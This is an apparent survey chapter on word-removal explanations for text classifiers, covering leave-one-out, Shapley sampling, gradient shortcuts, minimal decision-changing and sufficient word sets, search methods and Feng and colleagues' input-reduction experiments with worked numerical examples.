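Leave-one-out needs the fewest model runs of any way to remove words, but it can miss the importance of redundant words, like "superb" and "brilliant" in a review where either is enough for a positive label. Suppose a classifier gives such a review a 0.99 probability of being positive. With only one of the two words the probability is 0.97, and with neither it is 0.50. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, so low that a comma could score higher, even though removing both words lowers the probability by 0.49.

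The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added to an empty text. If "superb" is added before "brilliant", it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.97, a contribution of 0.47. If it is added after "brilliant", it raises the probability from 0.97 to 0.99, a contribution of 0.02. The average is 0.245, and "brilliant" gets the same score. The two scores add up to 0.49, the total rise from adding both words.

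For n words, write v(S) for the model's output when only the words in the set S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where S runs over all sets of words that leave out i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one.

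The exact formula needs the model's output for every subset, which is where 2^500 comes from. Ten parts have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. *llmSHAP* (2025) measured running times for inputs with four to ten parts. The time for exact Shapley values grew exponentially even in this range, while the time for single removals grew roughly linearly.

Sampling makes the calculation feasible. The investigator draws a random order of the 500 tokens, starts with all of them removed, puts them back in that order and records how much the output changes with each one. One order takes 501 runs and gives one contribution per token. A token's average contribution over many orders approaches its Shapley value. In the two-word example, each contribution is either 0.47 or 0.02 with equal probability, so an average over 100 orders will typically be off by about 0.02. For 500 tokens, 100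 orders take about 50,000 runs, and halving the error takes four times as many. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives a figure of a couple of hundred model calls or more for Shapley values. This is realistic for short prompts, but a single order of 500 tokens already takes more.

A Shapley value does not reveal how words work together, however. Imagine three classifiers that all give the full review 0.99 and the review without both words 0.50:

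| How the two words combine | Probability with only one of them | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.245 |
| Each adds its own share | 0.745 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Only both together count | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.245 |

Leave-one-out separates these cases, but the Shapley value does not. We can see how the two words interact by removing both and subtracting their single scores from the resulting drop. This gives 0.45 for the first classifier, 0 for the second and −0.49 for the third. Testing pairs is therefore useful, but not always enough. If the review contained a third word of praise that was sufficient by itself, removing any two would change little.

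Shapley values also depend more on the baseline than leave-one-out scores do, because the runs they require remove half of the words on average. Suppose the stand-in itself pushes the classifier towards "negative", so that the review with both words removed gets 0.30 instead of 0.50. Each Shapley value then rises from 0.245 to 0.345, while the leave-one-out scores stay at 0.02.

### The gradient shortcut

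A gradient gives every word a score at once. The justification is a first-order Taylor expansion, which uses the slope of a function at one point to predict its value at another point nearby. Let F be the model's output, e the embedding of one word, and g the gradient of F with respect to that embedding. If the embedding changes by δ, then

F(e + δ) ≈ F(e) + g·δ.

Turning the embedding into zeros means setting δ = −e, which gives F(0) ≈ F(e) − g·e. Rearranging gives

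F(e) − F(0) ≈ g·e.

The left side is the occlusion score with a zero vector, and the right side is gradient times input. One forward pass computes F, and one backward pass computes g for all 500 tokens at once. The same gradient also works for other replacement vectors. For example, if b is the embedding of the mask token, the estimate is g·(e − b), which requires no further passes.

The derivation does not cover deletion, because the gradient only describes changes to the vectors in a text of fixed length. Feng and colleagues nevertheless define importance by deletion and estimate it with gradient times input, because this selects the same words for removal as an exhaustive search. They observed this in their own models, and the mathematics does not guarantee it for others.

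Even for the zero vector, the estimate is reliable only when the change is small, and removing a word is often a large change. Suppose the log-odds of "positive" start at 6, a probability of 0.9975, and fall linearly to 0 as the embedding of "superb" shrinks to zeros. The probability then falls to 0.50, a drop of 0.4975. But at 0.9975 the probability curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025 per unit of log-odds, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. This problem is called saturation. Taking the gradient of the log-odds would solve it in this example, but units inside a network can saturate in the same way, and changing the output measure doesn't fix that.

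Interactions between words cause a different problem. Let a and b say how much of the embeddings of "superb" and "brilliant" is present, from 0 (all zeros) to 1 (intact). The formula

F(a, b) = 0.50 + 0.47a + 0.47b − 0.45ab

reproduces the four probabilities of the redundancy example. Its slope in a is 0.47 − 0.45b, which is 0.02 when both words are intact. The gradient therefore predicts the leave-one-out score perfectly, and misses the pair just as leave-one-out does. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope on the way from the baseline to the real input, gives 0.47 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.245, the same as the Shapley value in this case. It gives up most of the savings, though. Hase and colleagues spent 498 forward and backward passes on each input.

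*DeltaTrace* accounts for the full change with two forward passes and one backward pass. One forward pass runs on the original prompt, and the other runs on a version with all the words under study masked. The backward pass replaces the slope at each unit's original value (a tangent) with the slope of the line between its two recorded values (a secant). In the saturation example, the secant slope is 0.4975 / 6, or about 0.083, which recovers the whole drop. Where a layer multiplies two quantities that both changed, the method splits their joint effect equally, which would give "superb" and "brilliant" 0.245 each.

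The resulting scores add up to the measured change, but an unequal split would too, so adding up doesn't make them the only correct scores. They also divide the effect of masking all the words together, so a word's score doesn't estimate the effect of masking that word alone.

### Cheaper ways to remove words

Batching reduces the time needed but not the number of runs. A graphics processor can handle many altered copies of a text at once, which Hase and colleagues found much more efficient than running the copies one at a time. Memory limits the size of each batch. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) capped their batches at 32,768 tokens because each run stored a score for every vocabulary entry at every position. Under that cap, a batch holds 65 copies of a 500-token text, so leave-one-out takes eight batches.

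Removing whole phrases or sentences reduces the number of runs. If the 500 tokens form 25 sentences of equal length, scoring the sentences takes 26 runs, and scoring the tokens in the two highest-scoring sentences takes 40 more. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) tested the assumption behind this two-step search on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the score for removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the scores for removing its sentences one at a time.

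That is encouraging, but answers to such questions tend to depend on only a few sentences. In a review where "superb" and "brilliant" share a sentence, removing that sentence reveals their joint effect. If they are in different sentences, each sentence scores 0.02 and the search may discard both without testing any individual words. Another way to reduce the number of runs is to choose each removal based on the results so far, as *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) does.

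Models that process text from left to right allow a further saving in computation, because a token's internal vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing token 300 leaves the vectors for the first 299 unchanged, so a program can store them and restart at the gap. In theory, this halves the work of removing each token in turn, and Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times on the 70-billion-parameter model. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors. This method doesn't work for BERT, where the vectors at every position depend on the words on both sides. It also helps little when a method removes many words at random, because one of the first few tokens is usually among them.

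Liu and colleagues also tried substituting smaller models. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the large model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. However, these scores explain the smaller model, and even with a high correlation, the two models may treat individual sentences differently. It is safer to use the smaller model to discard unpromising sentences and then score the rest with the large one.

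Investigators can also remove random sets of words and fit a simple model to the results. The best-known method of this kind, LIME, predicts the output as a constant plus a weight for each word that is present, and uses the weights as scores. It gives more influence to altered texts that stay close to the original. If the four versions of the redundancy example have equal influence, the fit gives each word a weight of 0.245. But it predicts 1.10 for the full review and 0.61 for the review with neither word, when the real values are 0.99 and 0.50. The second word of praise adds little once the first is there, but the fitted model adds the same weight for a word whether or not the other is present. Finding 500 weights and the constant also takes at least 501 runs, unless the fit assumes that most of the weights are zero.

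*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees, which can represent interactions between words. An input of 100 words or other parts has about 79 million possible sets of up to five parts. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 model runs to find interactions among these sets, and ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the fact that when a set of words interacts strongly, the sets with one word fewer usually do too. In tests on sentiment and image captions, more than 80 per cent of these smaller sets were also among the strongest.

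Even so, finding interactions takes far more model runs than leave-one-out. Butler and colleagues used more runs for longer inputs, and their settings give between 9,000 and 36,000 runs for 500 words. A random set also keeps only about half of the words, so the trees describe how the model treats half-masked text. They can predict the model's output on such text well and still be wrong about the intact review.

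### Running times

Running times differ less than run counts do. For 500 inputs of up to 512 tokens on BERT, Hase and colleagues needed 2.5 minutes with a plain gradient and 2.5 hours with LIME. LIME took only 60 times as long, although it ran the model 996 times per input and the gradient needed one forward and one backward pass. Batching and fixed overheads presumably explain why the gap in time was not larger. Integrated gradients took 11 hours, so a method that uses gradients is not necessarily faster than one that removes words.

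The same pattern holds for larger models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient times input took 0.63 seconds per review, and integrated gradients took 6.45. ReAGent and value zeroing, which require repeated replacements and model runs, took 17.5 and 45.2 seconds.

*PLEX* (2025) explains text classifiers without removing words. It reports taking 0.52 seconds for short sentences, compared with 5.67 seconds each for LIME and SHAP, a popular estimator of Shapley values, with 256 removals each. It also claims that the computation LIME and SHAP require grows exponentially with sentence length. That is true of exact Shapley values, but with a fixed number of removals, the number of runs stays the same and only the computation per run grows.

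Tang and colleagues timed a method that fits a sparse sum to 64 random removals, using a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded conversations. Each explained passage took 9.5 seconds in one collection and 25.5 seconds in another with longer conversations. Reading off the model's attention weights took about 0.2 seconds in the first collection. The 9.5-second figure works out to about 0.15 seconds per run. At that speed, a 500-token text would take about 75 seconds for leave-one-out, about two hours for Shapley values with 100 random orders, and about five hours for every pair of tokens.

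## How can the smallest decision-changing set of words be found?

People often want to know which words would have to be missing from a text for a model to decide differently, and they can't learn this from scores for single words. Martens and Provost addressed this question in their 2014 paper, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, for companies that want to keep their advertisements off objectionable web pages. They define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. For one page that a classifier labelled as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because such sites often greet visitors and ask them to confirm that they are adults.

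Li and colleagues posed the problem for neural networks two years later. Let e be a text, L_e the label that the model gives it, D a set of its words and e − D the text without them. The task is to

minimise |D| subject to L_{e−D} ≠ L_e,

where |D| is the number of words in D. Deleting a single word is often not enough. Pham and colleagues deleted each word in turn from "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age", and their classifier still labelled every version positive with a confidence of 1.0. A decision-changing set for that sentence therefore needs at least two words. Some texts have no such set. If a classifier labels the one-word review "good" positive and also labels an empty text positive, no deletion can change the label.

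### Why exact search is out of reach

"Minimal" can mean two things here. *Counterfactual explanation algorithms for behavioral and textual data* calls a set of words minimal if the class changes only when every word in the set is removed. Li and colleagues use a stricter definition, the fewest words overall. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains "acting" and at least one of five adjectives. If a review contains all six words, removing the five adjectives changes the label, and putting any one of them back restores it. The five adjectives are minimal in the first sense but not the second, because removing "acting" alone also changes the label.

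Finding the smallest set by brute force is impractical for all but short texts. A review of 120 words has about 10^36 subsets. Testing the smallest subsets first helps at first, since there are only 120 single words and 7,140 pairs. But proving that a six-word set is the smallest requires ruling out every set of up to five words, which takes about 199 million model runs.

Someone who can inspect the model may be able to find the smallest set without trying all combinations of words, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that the optimal solution requires trying them all is too strong as a general statement. A linear classifier adds up one weight per word, so the best choice is always to remove the words that contribute most to the label. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that this works for linear models and that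 the problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, even when all the weights are known. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the input's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Their proof uses vertex cover, a classic problem about graphs, and it is easy to see the connection with words. Imagine a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both words of any pair on a list:

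- "superb" and "acting"
- "superb" and "script"
- "brilliant" and "script"

To change the label, we have to remove at least one word from every pair. Removing "superb" and "script" is enough, but no single word appears in every pair. With hundreds of overlapping pairs, finding the fewest words becomes very hard. A ReLU network can represent any such list of pairs, so a fast method that worked for every network would also solve vertex cover quickly.

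This result concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular trained classifier. Vertex cover is manageable when the answer is small. One can pick an unbroken pair, try removing each of its two words, and repeat, which gives at most 64 branches for a six-word answer. A small answer helps less with networks in general. Barceló and colleagues show that, under an unproven assumption from complexity theory, the problem is harder for some deep networks than for shallow ones even when the number of changes is small.

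### Learning which words to remove

Li and colleagues settle for an approximate answer and train a second model to find it. This second model is called a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. Training repeats four steps:

1. The classifier reads a review and gives it a label. Its weights stay frozen throughout.
2. For each word, the policy takes the classifier's internal representation at that word and outputs a probability of removal. A random draw with that probability sets z to 1 (remove) or 0 (keep).
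3. The classifier labels the review again without the removed words.
4. The policy receives a reward, and its weights shift to make well-rewarded choices more likely.

The reward is 1/|D| if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Changing the label with one word earns 1, with two words 1/2, and with ten words 1/10. Li and colleagues then subtract a penalty, γ times the number of switches between keeping and removing within each sentence, to encourage the policy to remove whole phrases. These are the rewards for three choices in the middle of a sentence, assuming that each changes the label:

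| Choices for six consecutive words | Switches | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| keep, keep, remove, remove, keep, keep | 2 | 1/2 − 2γ |
| keep, remove, keep, remove, keep, keep | 4 | 1/2 − 4γ |
| keep, remove, remove, remove, keep, keep | 2 | 1/3 − 2γ |

Removing two adjacent words always gives a higher reward than removing two separate ones. If γ is above 1/12, even removing three adjacent words gives a higher reward than removing two separate ones. If γ is above 1/8, removing two separate words gives a lower reward than removing nothing, which gives 0. Maximizing this reward is therefore not the same as finding the smallest set, which was the original problem. The paper doesn't report γ, so we can't tell how far the two goals diverge.

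Another gap is that the original problem requires the label to change, while the policy only maximises its average reward. Suppose that, in a group of similar reviews, removing "superb" changes the label 60 per cent of the time, while removing "superb" and "brilliant" always does. Leaving aside the penalty, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, so the policy does better by removing only "superb", even though this fails to change the label in four reviews out of ten.

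Ordinary gradient training doesn't work here, because the label either changes or stays the same, and there is no slope to follow from the reward back to the choices. Li and colleagues use the likelihood-ratio method instead, which estimates the gradient from random draws:

∇J ≈ ∇log π(z) · (R − b).

J is the average reward, π(z) the probability the policy gave to the choices in this draw, R the reward for those choices, and b the reward a third network predicted for this review. Li and colleagues call b a baseline, meaning a number to compare the reward with, not a stand-in for removed words. Subtracting b from R makes the estimates vary less without biasing them.

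Suppose the policy removes "superb" and a comma, the label changes, and the reward is 0.5 when the predicted reward was 0.2. The reward is 0.3 higher than predicted, so training makes every choice in this draw more likely, including removing the comma. If the label had stayed the same, the difference would have been −0.2 and every choice would have become less likely. In any one draw, the comma gets the same credit as "superb". The two are distinguished only over many draws, because removing "superb" changes the label more often. Learning this way can take a lot of data. Early in training, a policy that removes half of a 120-word review gets a reward of at most 1/60, even when the label changes.

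Once trained, the policy can propose a set of words for a new review with one run of the classifier, plus a second run to check that the label changes.

### What the hotel reviews show

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, averaging 120 words each. Guests had rated separate aspects of each hotel from 1 to 5, and the study used the ratings for value, rooms, service and location. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model could predict the service rating from complaints about the room. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues selected, for each aspect, the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the average of the others.

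They explained two classifiers. One was a bidirectional LSTM, and the other was a memory network, which uses attention to weigh the words and sentences of a review. Their accuracy in per cent, along with that of a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) that used pairs of neighbouring words, was:

| Model | Service | Location | Rooms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 37.5 | 51.4 | 29.8 | 30.5 |
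| Memory network | 43.2 | 54.0 | 39.4 | 38.0 |
| Support vector machine | 43.2 | 53.1 | 41.1 | 46.1 |

The published evidence for the search consists of four sample reviews, with the removed words marked for each network. Li and colleagues say that the policy finds phrases that express sentiment about the relevant aspect. They don't report how often the label changed or how many words the policy removed on average, and they don't compare it with a simpler search or check whether smaller sets existed. Checking for smaller sets would have been feasible. For a 120-word review, it takes 7,260 runs to test the removal of every single word and every pair. If none of those removals changes the label, a three-word set that does is the smallest possible.

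The samples are also weaker evidence than they look. The penalty on switches rewards removing contiguous words, so we should expect the policy to remove phrases. With five possible ratings, a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 5 to 1. Words whose removal moves the prediction by one point might explain little about why the model gave the service a good rating.

For the LSTM, the policy removed more words than for the memory network and sometimes deleted passages about other aspects or the hotel as a whole. The memory network is more accurate on all four aspects, by 2.6 to 9.6 points, but Li and colleagues are wrong to take its neater deletions as a sign that it is the better model.

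A classifier can need few deletions simply because its top two labels were almost equally probable. If it gives one rating a probability of 0.31 and another 0.30, removing almost any word could change the order. A more confident classifier may need many deletions even if it relies on all the right words. The policy also takes each classifier's internal representations as input, so the LSTM's deletions could be messy because its representations are harder for the policy to use. Li and colleagues judge the explanations by how plausible they look, but if the LSTM really does use remarks about the room to rate the service, a set that includes those remarks is a faithful explanation and a neater one would be misleading.

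They also distinguish their method from adversarial attacks, which look for tiny changes that fool a model. They argue that attacks expose flaws using inputs that people can hardly tell from real ones, and usually don't explain decisions. The goals differ, but the searches are similar. Looking for the fewest deletions that change a label means looking for where the classifier's decision is easiest to change, and that may be a quirk of the classifier.

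### Greedy, beam and local search

The obvious rival to a learned policy is greedy search: remove the word whose deletion lowers the label's probability most, score the remaining words again, and repeat until the label changes. Finding six words in a 120-word review this way takes 705 runs. Greedy search can be led astray by words that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier responds to deletions from "a funny film with superb acting and a brilliant script" as follows:

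| Words removed | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| "funny" | 0.70 |
| "superb" | 0.85 |
| "brilliant" | 0.85 |
| "funny" and either of the others | 0.62 |
| "superb" and "brilliant" | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.35 |

Greedy search removes "funny" first because it has the largest effect, but then has to remove "superb" and "brilliant" as well. The smallest set is just those last two words. Trimming finds it, because putting "funny" back leaves the probability at 0.40, which shows that removing "funny" was unnecessary. Trimming guarantees that putting back any single word from the final set would restore the label, but a different, smaller set may still exist, as in the example of "acting" and the five adjectives.

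Beam search keeps several partial sets at each step. With a beam of two, it would keep "funny" and either "superb" or "brilliant" after the first step, then find the two-word set at the second. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) used a beam of 100 to rank the words of film-review sentences averaging 19 words, for a RoBERTa classifier. For one measure, they removed the words from highest-ranked to lowest and averaged the drop in probability over all steps. This average was 0.740 for beam search, 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP and 0.509 for leave-one-out.

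The beam search had an advantage because it optimised a combination of this measure and a similar one for adding words. Still, the gap shows how far the leave-one-out ranking can be from a good order of removal. Zhou and Shah found little improvement beyond a beam size of 10. They also checked whether the search was exploiting weaknesses in the model, as adversarial attacks do, and found no strong evidence that it was.

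Hase and colleagues compared search methods more broadly, giving most of them about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. They fixed the share of tokens to remove, at 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and looked for the tokens whose removal most lowered the probability of the predicted label, not for the smallest set that changed the label. They called the average drop comprehensiveness.

Their own method, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets of the required size. In each of the ten runs it repeatedly swaps a token in the set for one outside it, skips sets that any of the runs has already tried, and keeps a new set only if it does better. The competitors include random search, which draws 1,000 sets and takes the best, and Taylor search, a beam search that uses gradients to guess which swaps will help. For normally trained BERT classifiers, the average drops in percentage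 points were:

| Collection (average tokens per text) | Random search | LIME | Taylor search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (24) | 87.4 | 82.2 | 73.2 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ (120) | 55.8 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 72.8 |
| FEVER (279) | 32.5 | 33.9 | 24.5 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC (315) | 35.3 | 39.8 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| Evidence Inference (482) | 42.8 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 56.3 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its lead was tiny on SNLI, probably because the texts are so short. There are only 276 ways to remove two of 24 tokens, and 1,000 random draws will find nearly all of them. On BoolQ, where texts have 120 tokens and there are about 10^16 ways to remove 12 of them, local search led by 17 points. Taylor search did worse than random search on all five collections, which suggests that a beam helps little when its candidates are chosen using a poor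 estimate.

On short film-review sentences, Hase and colleagues could try every set of words. According to the supplement, this exhaustive search produced an average drop of 56.29 points, compared with 56.28 for parallel local search and 56.11 for random search. The reinforcement-learning method lacks this kind of check. To find a decision-changing set, an investigator could run the same local search for one word, then two, then three, and so on until the label changes.

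Hase and colleagues left learned explainers out of their comparison because one had done far worse in early experiments than gradient search, according to their supplement. Gradient search adjusts removal probabilities separately for each text, and it did worse than random search in every comparison in their main results. They suggest that it may be hard to learn a single rule that produces good explanations for all inputs. They give no figures for the learned explainer, and it wasn't the policy of Li and colleagues, so this is only weak evidence against that policy, though there is even less in its favour. For a handful of texts, greedy search with trimming or local search is the better choice. A policy might be worth using for millions of texts, if someone first showed that the sets it finds are close to the smallest.

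None of these practical methods is guaranteed to find a set close to the smallest. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) gives such a guarantee for greedy search, but for replacing words in an attack. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that each change has less effect the more changes come before it. Redundant words break this condition. When either of two words of praise is enough to keep a prediction positive, removing the second has a much larger effect than removing the first. The guarantee therefore fails when words are redundant, which is when searching for sets matters most. A more recent method, FRED by Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), looks for a minimal set of words whose removal has the strongest influence on the prediction, which need not be the smallest set that changes the label.

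### Words that change a label and words that keep it

A decision-changing set is easy to confuse with a sufficient set, the words that are enough to keep the label when everything else is gone. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls them contrastive and sufficient reasons. They can differ even for the same review. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive because of "superb" and "brilliant", and would label it negative without them:

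| How the two words combine | Smallest set whose removal changes the label | Smallest set that keeps the label |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Both words | Either word |
| Only both together count | Either word | Both words |

If a review contains ten interchangeable words of praise, the decision-changing set has all ten words and the sufficient set has one. A decision-changing set is necessary only as a whole, although people sometimes call its individual words necessary. If either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough to make a review positive, removing only one of them leaves it positive.

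Whether a set of words is sufficient also depends on what may fill the other positions. Barceló and colleagues require the label to hold whatever the remaining features are. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) also considers a weaker version, in which the remaining features are replaced with one fixed stand-in, such as the mask token. "Superb" might be sufficient when every other word is a mask token, but not when the other words can be anything, because one of them could be "not".

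The two kinds of set also differ in how hard they are to find. These are the results of Barceló and colleagues, who use the strict definition of "sufficient":

| Model | Fewest changes that alter the label | Fewest features that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Solvable in polynomial time | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Solvable in polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, believed to be harder still |

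Verifying a decision-changing set takes one run of the model without those words. Under the strict definition, verifying a sufficient set means considering every possible way to fill the other positions. If a fixed stand-in fills those positions, one run is enough again, but Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set for a ReLU network remains NP-complete. They also show that, for n features and any ε above zero, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest. The full text is at most n times as large as the smallest set, so this result rules out nearly every useful guarantee. A search can still do well on ordinary texts.

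Bassan and colleagues respond by training the classifier to mark a sufficient set as part of its output. The training rewards accurate labels, small sets, and labels that stay the same when mask tokens replace all the unmarked words. They compared this with Anchors and SIS, two methods that search for sufficient sets after training, on film reviews from IMDB and sentence pairs from SNLI. All the classifiers were based on BERT:

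| Method | IMDB: share of text in the set | IMDB: label stays the same | SNLI: share of text in the set | SNLI: label stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 10% | 40.2% |
| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| Joint training | 29.0% | 98.1% | 39% | 95.9% |

On IMDB, a jointly trained explainer takes about a thousandth of a second per review, compared with 14.9 seconds for SIS, but joint training lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. Its sets are also larger than those from SIS, and on IMDB they are hardly more reliable. The learned explainer works well here, unlike in the early trials by Hase and colleagues, but the classifier was trained with it to give the same label when only the marked words remain. Joint training therefore explains a new model, whereas Li and colleagues kept their classifier frozen because they wanted to explain an existing one.

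## What remains when the least important words are deleted?

Input reduction, introduced by Feng and colleagues in 2018, also looks for a set of words sufficient for a classifier's prediction, but without retraining the classifier. It repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least, stopping when any further deletion would change the prediction. The remaining words were often fragments like "did" or "the based", which tell a person almost nothing about the question, even though the model's answer stayed the same and the method is meant to leave the important words.

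### How input reduction works

1. The model reads the full input, and the investigator records the label it predicts. The correct label plays no part.
2. Gradient times input gives every word a score for that label.
3. The investigator deletes the lowest-scoring word and runs the model again.
4. If the prediction is the same, steps 2 and 3 repeat on the shorter input. If it has changed, the last word goes back in and the process stops.

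A word that counts against the prediction has a negative score, so it is deleted before a word that makes no difference. Deleting such words can raise the model's confidence, so it is less surprising than it looks when the model is more confident on a fragment than on the full question.

Deleting only the lowest-scoring word at each step can end the process too early, if that word is necessary but another could still be removed. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which considers the k lowest-scoring words at each step. They capped k at five because larger beams gave comparable results. With L words left, k is the smaller of 5 and L − 3, but never below 1, so the beam narrows from five candidates at eight words to one at four. They wanted to find the shortest possible fragments, so the results show how far a text can shrink, not how much of it a model normally uses.

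### Three models from 2017

Feng and colleagues ran the experiment on three tasks that each have two inputs, and shortened only one input in each task. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture.

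| Task | Model | Shortened | Left intact | Accuracy on full inputs | Average words left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | DrQA | Question | Paragraph | 77.4% | 2.27 |
| SNLI | BiMPM | Hypothesis | Premise | 85.7% | 1.50 |
| VQA | Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer | Question | Picture | 61.6% | 2.30 |

All three models date from 2017, the year before BERT, and process text with LSTMs. For SQuAD, a prediction counted as unchanged only if the model marked exactly the same span. The shortened SNLI hypotheses averaged 1.50 words, so at least half were reduced to a single word if every hypothesis kept at least one. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

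Feng and colleagues chose paired inputs because the results are easier to see with them. Nobody can answer a question about a paragraph once the question is reduced to the word "did", whereas a single word of a film review may well be enough to judge its sentiment. They report similar results for sentiment and quiz questions but give no figures.

### From a question to a fragment

The best-known example comes from a SQuAD paragraph about Nikola Tesla. John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortens it to "did". The model still selects "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91.

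A second example shows each step. The paragraph says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility before the Super Bowl, and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. DrQA gives one probability for where the answer begins and another for where it ends:

| Question | Confidence in start and end | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
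| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

Once the first word, "Broncos", is deleted, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, and the paragraph mentions two practice grounds. The model still answers Stanford University, about as confidently as before. A heat map of the full question would not have highlighted "Broncos", because it had the lowest score. The later deletions matter less to a person, who could still guess that "Where did practice Super?" asks for a practice ground. Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as high throughout, but it drops by about half when "Where" is deleted,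 even though the answer remains correct.

Confidence also falls in other cases. For the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", BiMPM correctly labels "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction. When the hypothesis is reduced to "dancing", confidence falls from 0.977 to 0.706. This fragment is one of the stranger ones because "dancing" by itself agrees with the premise. For a VQA question about the color of a flower, shortened to "flower?", the paper reports a slight fall in confidence from 0.827 to 0.819 in one place and a rise from 0.847 to 0.918 in another.

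The paper's appendix has many more examples, and they are more mixed than the famous ones:

| Full text | What remains | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "there are vehicles" (premise: "trucks racing") | are | Entailment |
| "the man is wearing a blue shirt" (premise: a man in a black shirt plays a guitar) | blue | Contradiction |
| "a man is sleeping" (premise: a man adjusts dials) | sleeping | Contradiction |
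| "are there any clouds in the sky" | are clouds | Yes |
| "what color is the skiers backpack" | color | Black |
| "if the man steps forward, will he fall onto the track" | if the fall the | No |

Many of the remaining fragments are nonsensical, but some still make sense. "Blue" is the word that conflicts with the premise, and "sleeping" is a reasonable summary of why the other hypothesis is false. "Are clouds" is clumsy English but usable as a question. "Are" and "if the fall the" are useless.

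### Could people use the fragments?

Feng and colleagues tested this with crowd workers. For each task, they drew 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and shortened them. One group of workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. The model's accuracy on the reduced inputs was 100 per cent by construction.

In a second study, workers saw an original input with two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and the other by random deletion, and chose the version they preferred. If the words left by input reduction made sense as a summary of the original, workers should have preferred that version.

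| Task | Accuracy with original | Accuracy with reduced input | Preferred the reduced input to the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer overlaps with the right one, and the other figures are percentage accuracies. The drops for SQuAD, VQA and entailment are too large to dismiss. Accuracy on neutral pairs hardly changed, but workers who can't tell what a fragment means will tend to answer "neutral", which is correct for these pairs. The small change therefore doesn't show that the fragments were clear.

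Adding up the workers' accuracies for the three SNLI labels allows for such habits. If workers had chosen labels without regard to the content, the sum would be about 100, however much they favoured one label. It is 140.9 with reduced inputs and 208.0 with the originals, so people still got some information from what was left. At least for SNLI, Feng and colleagues go too far when they say that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label.

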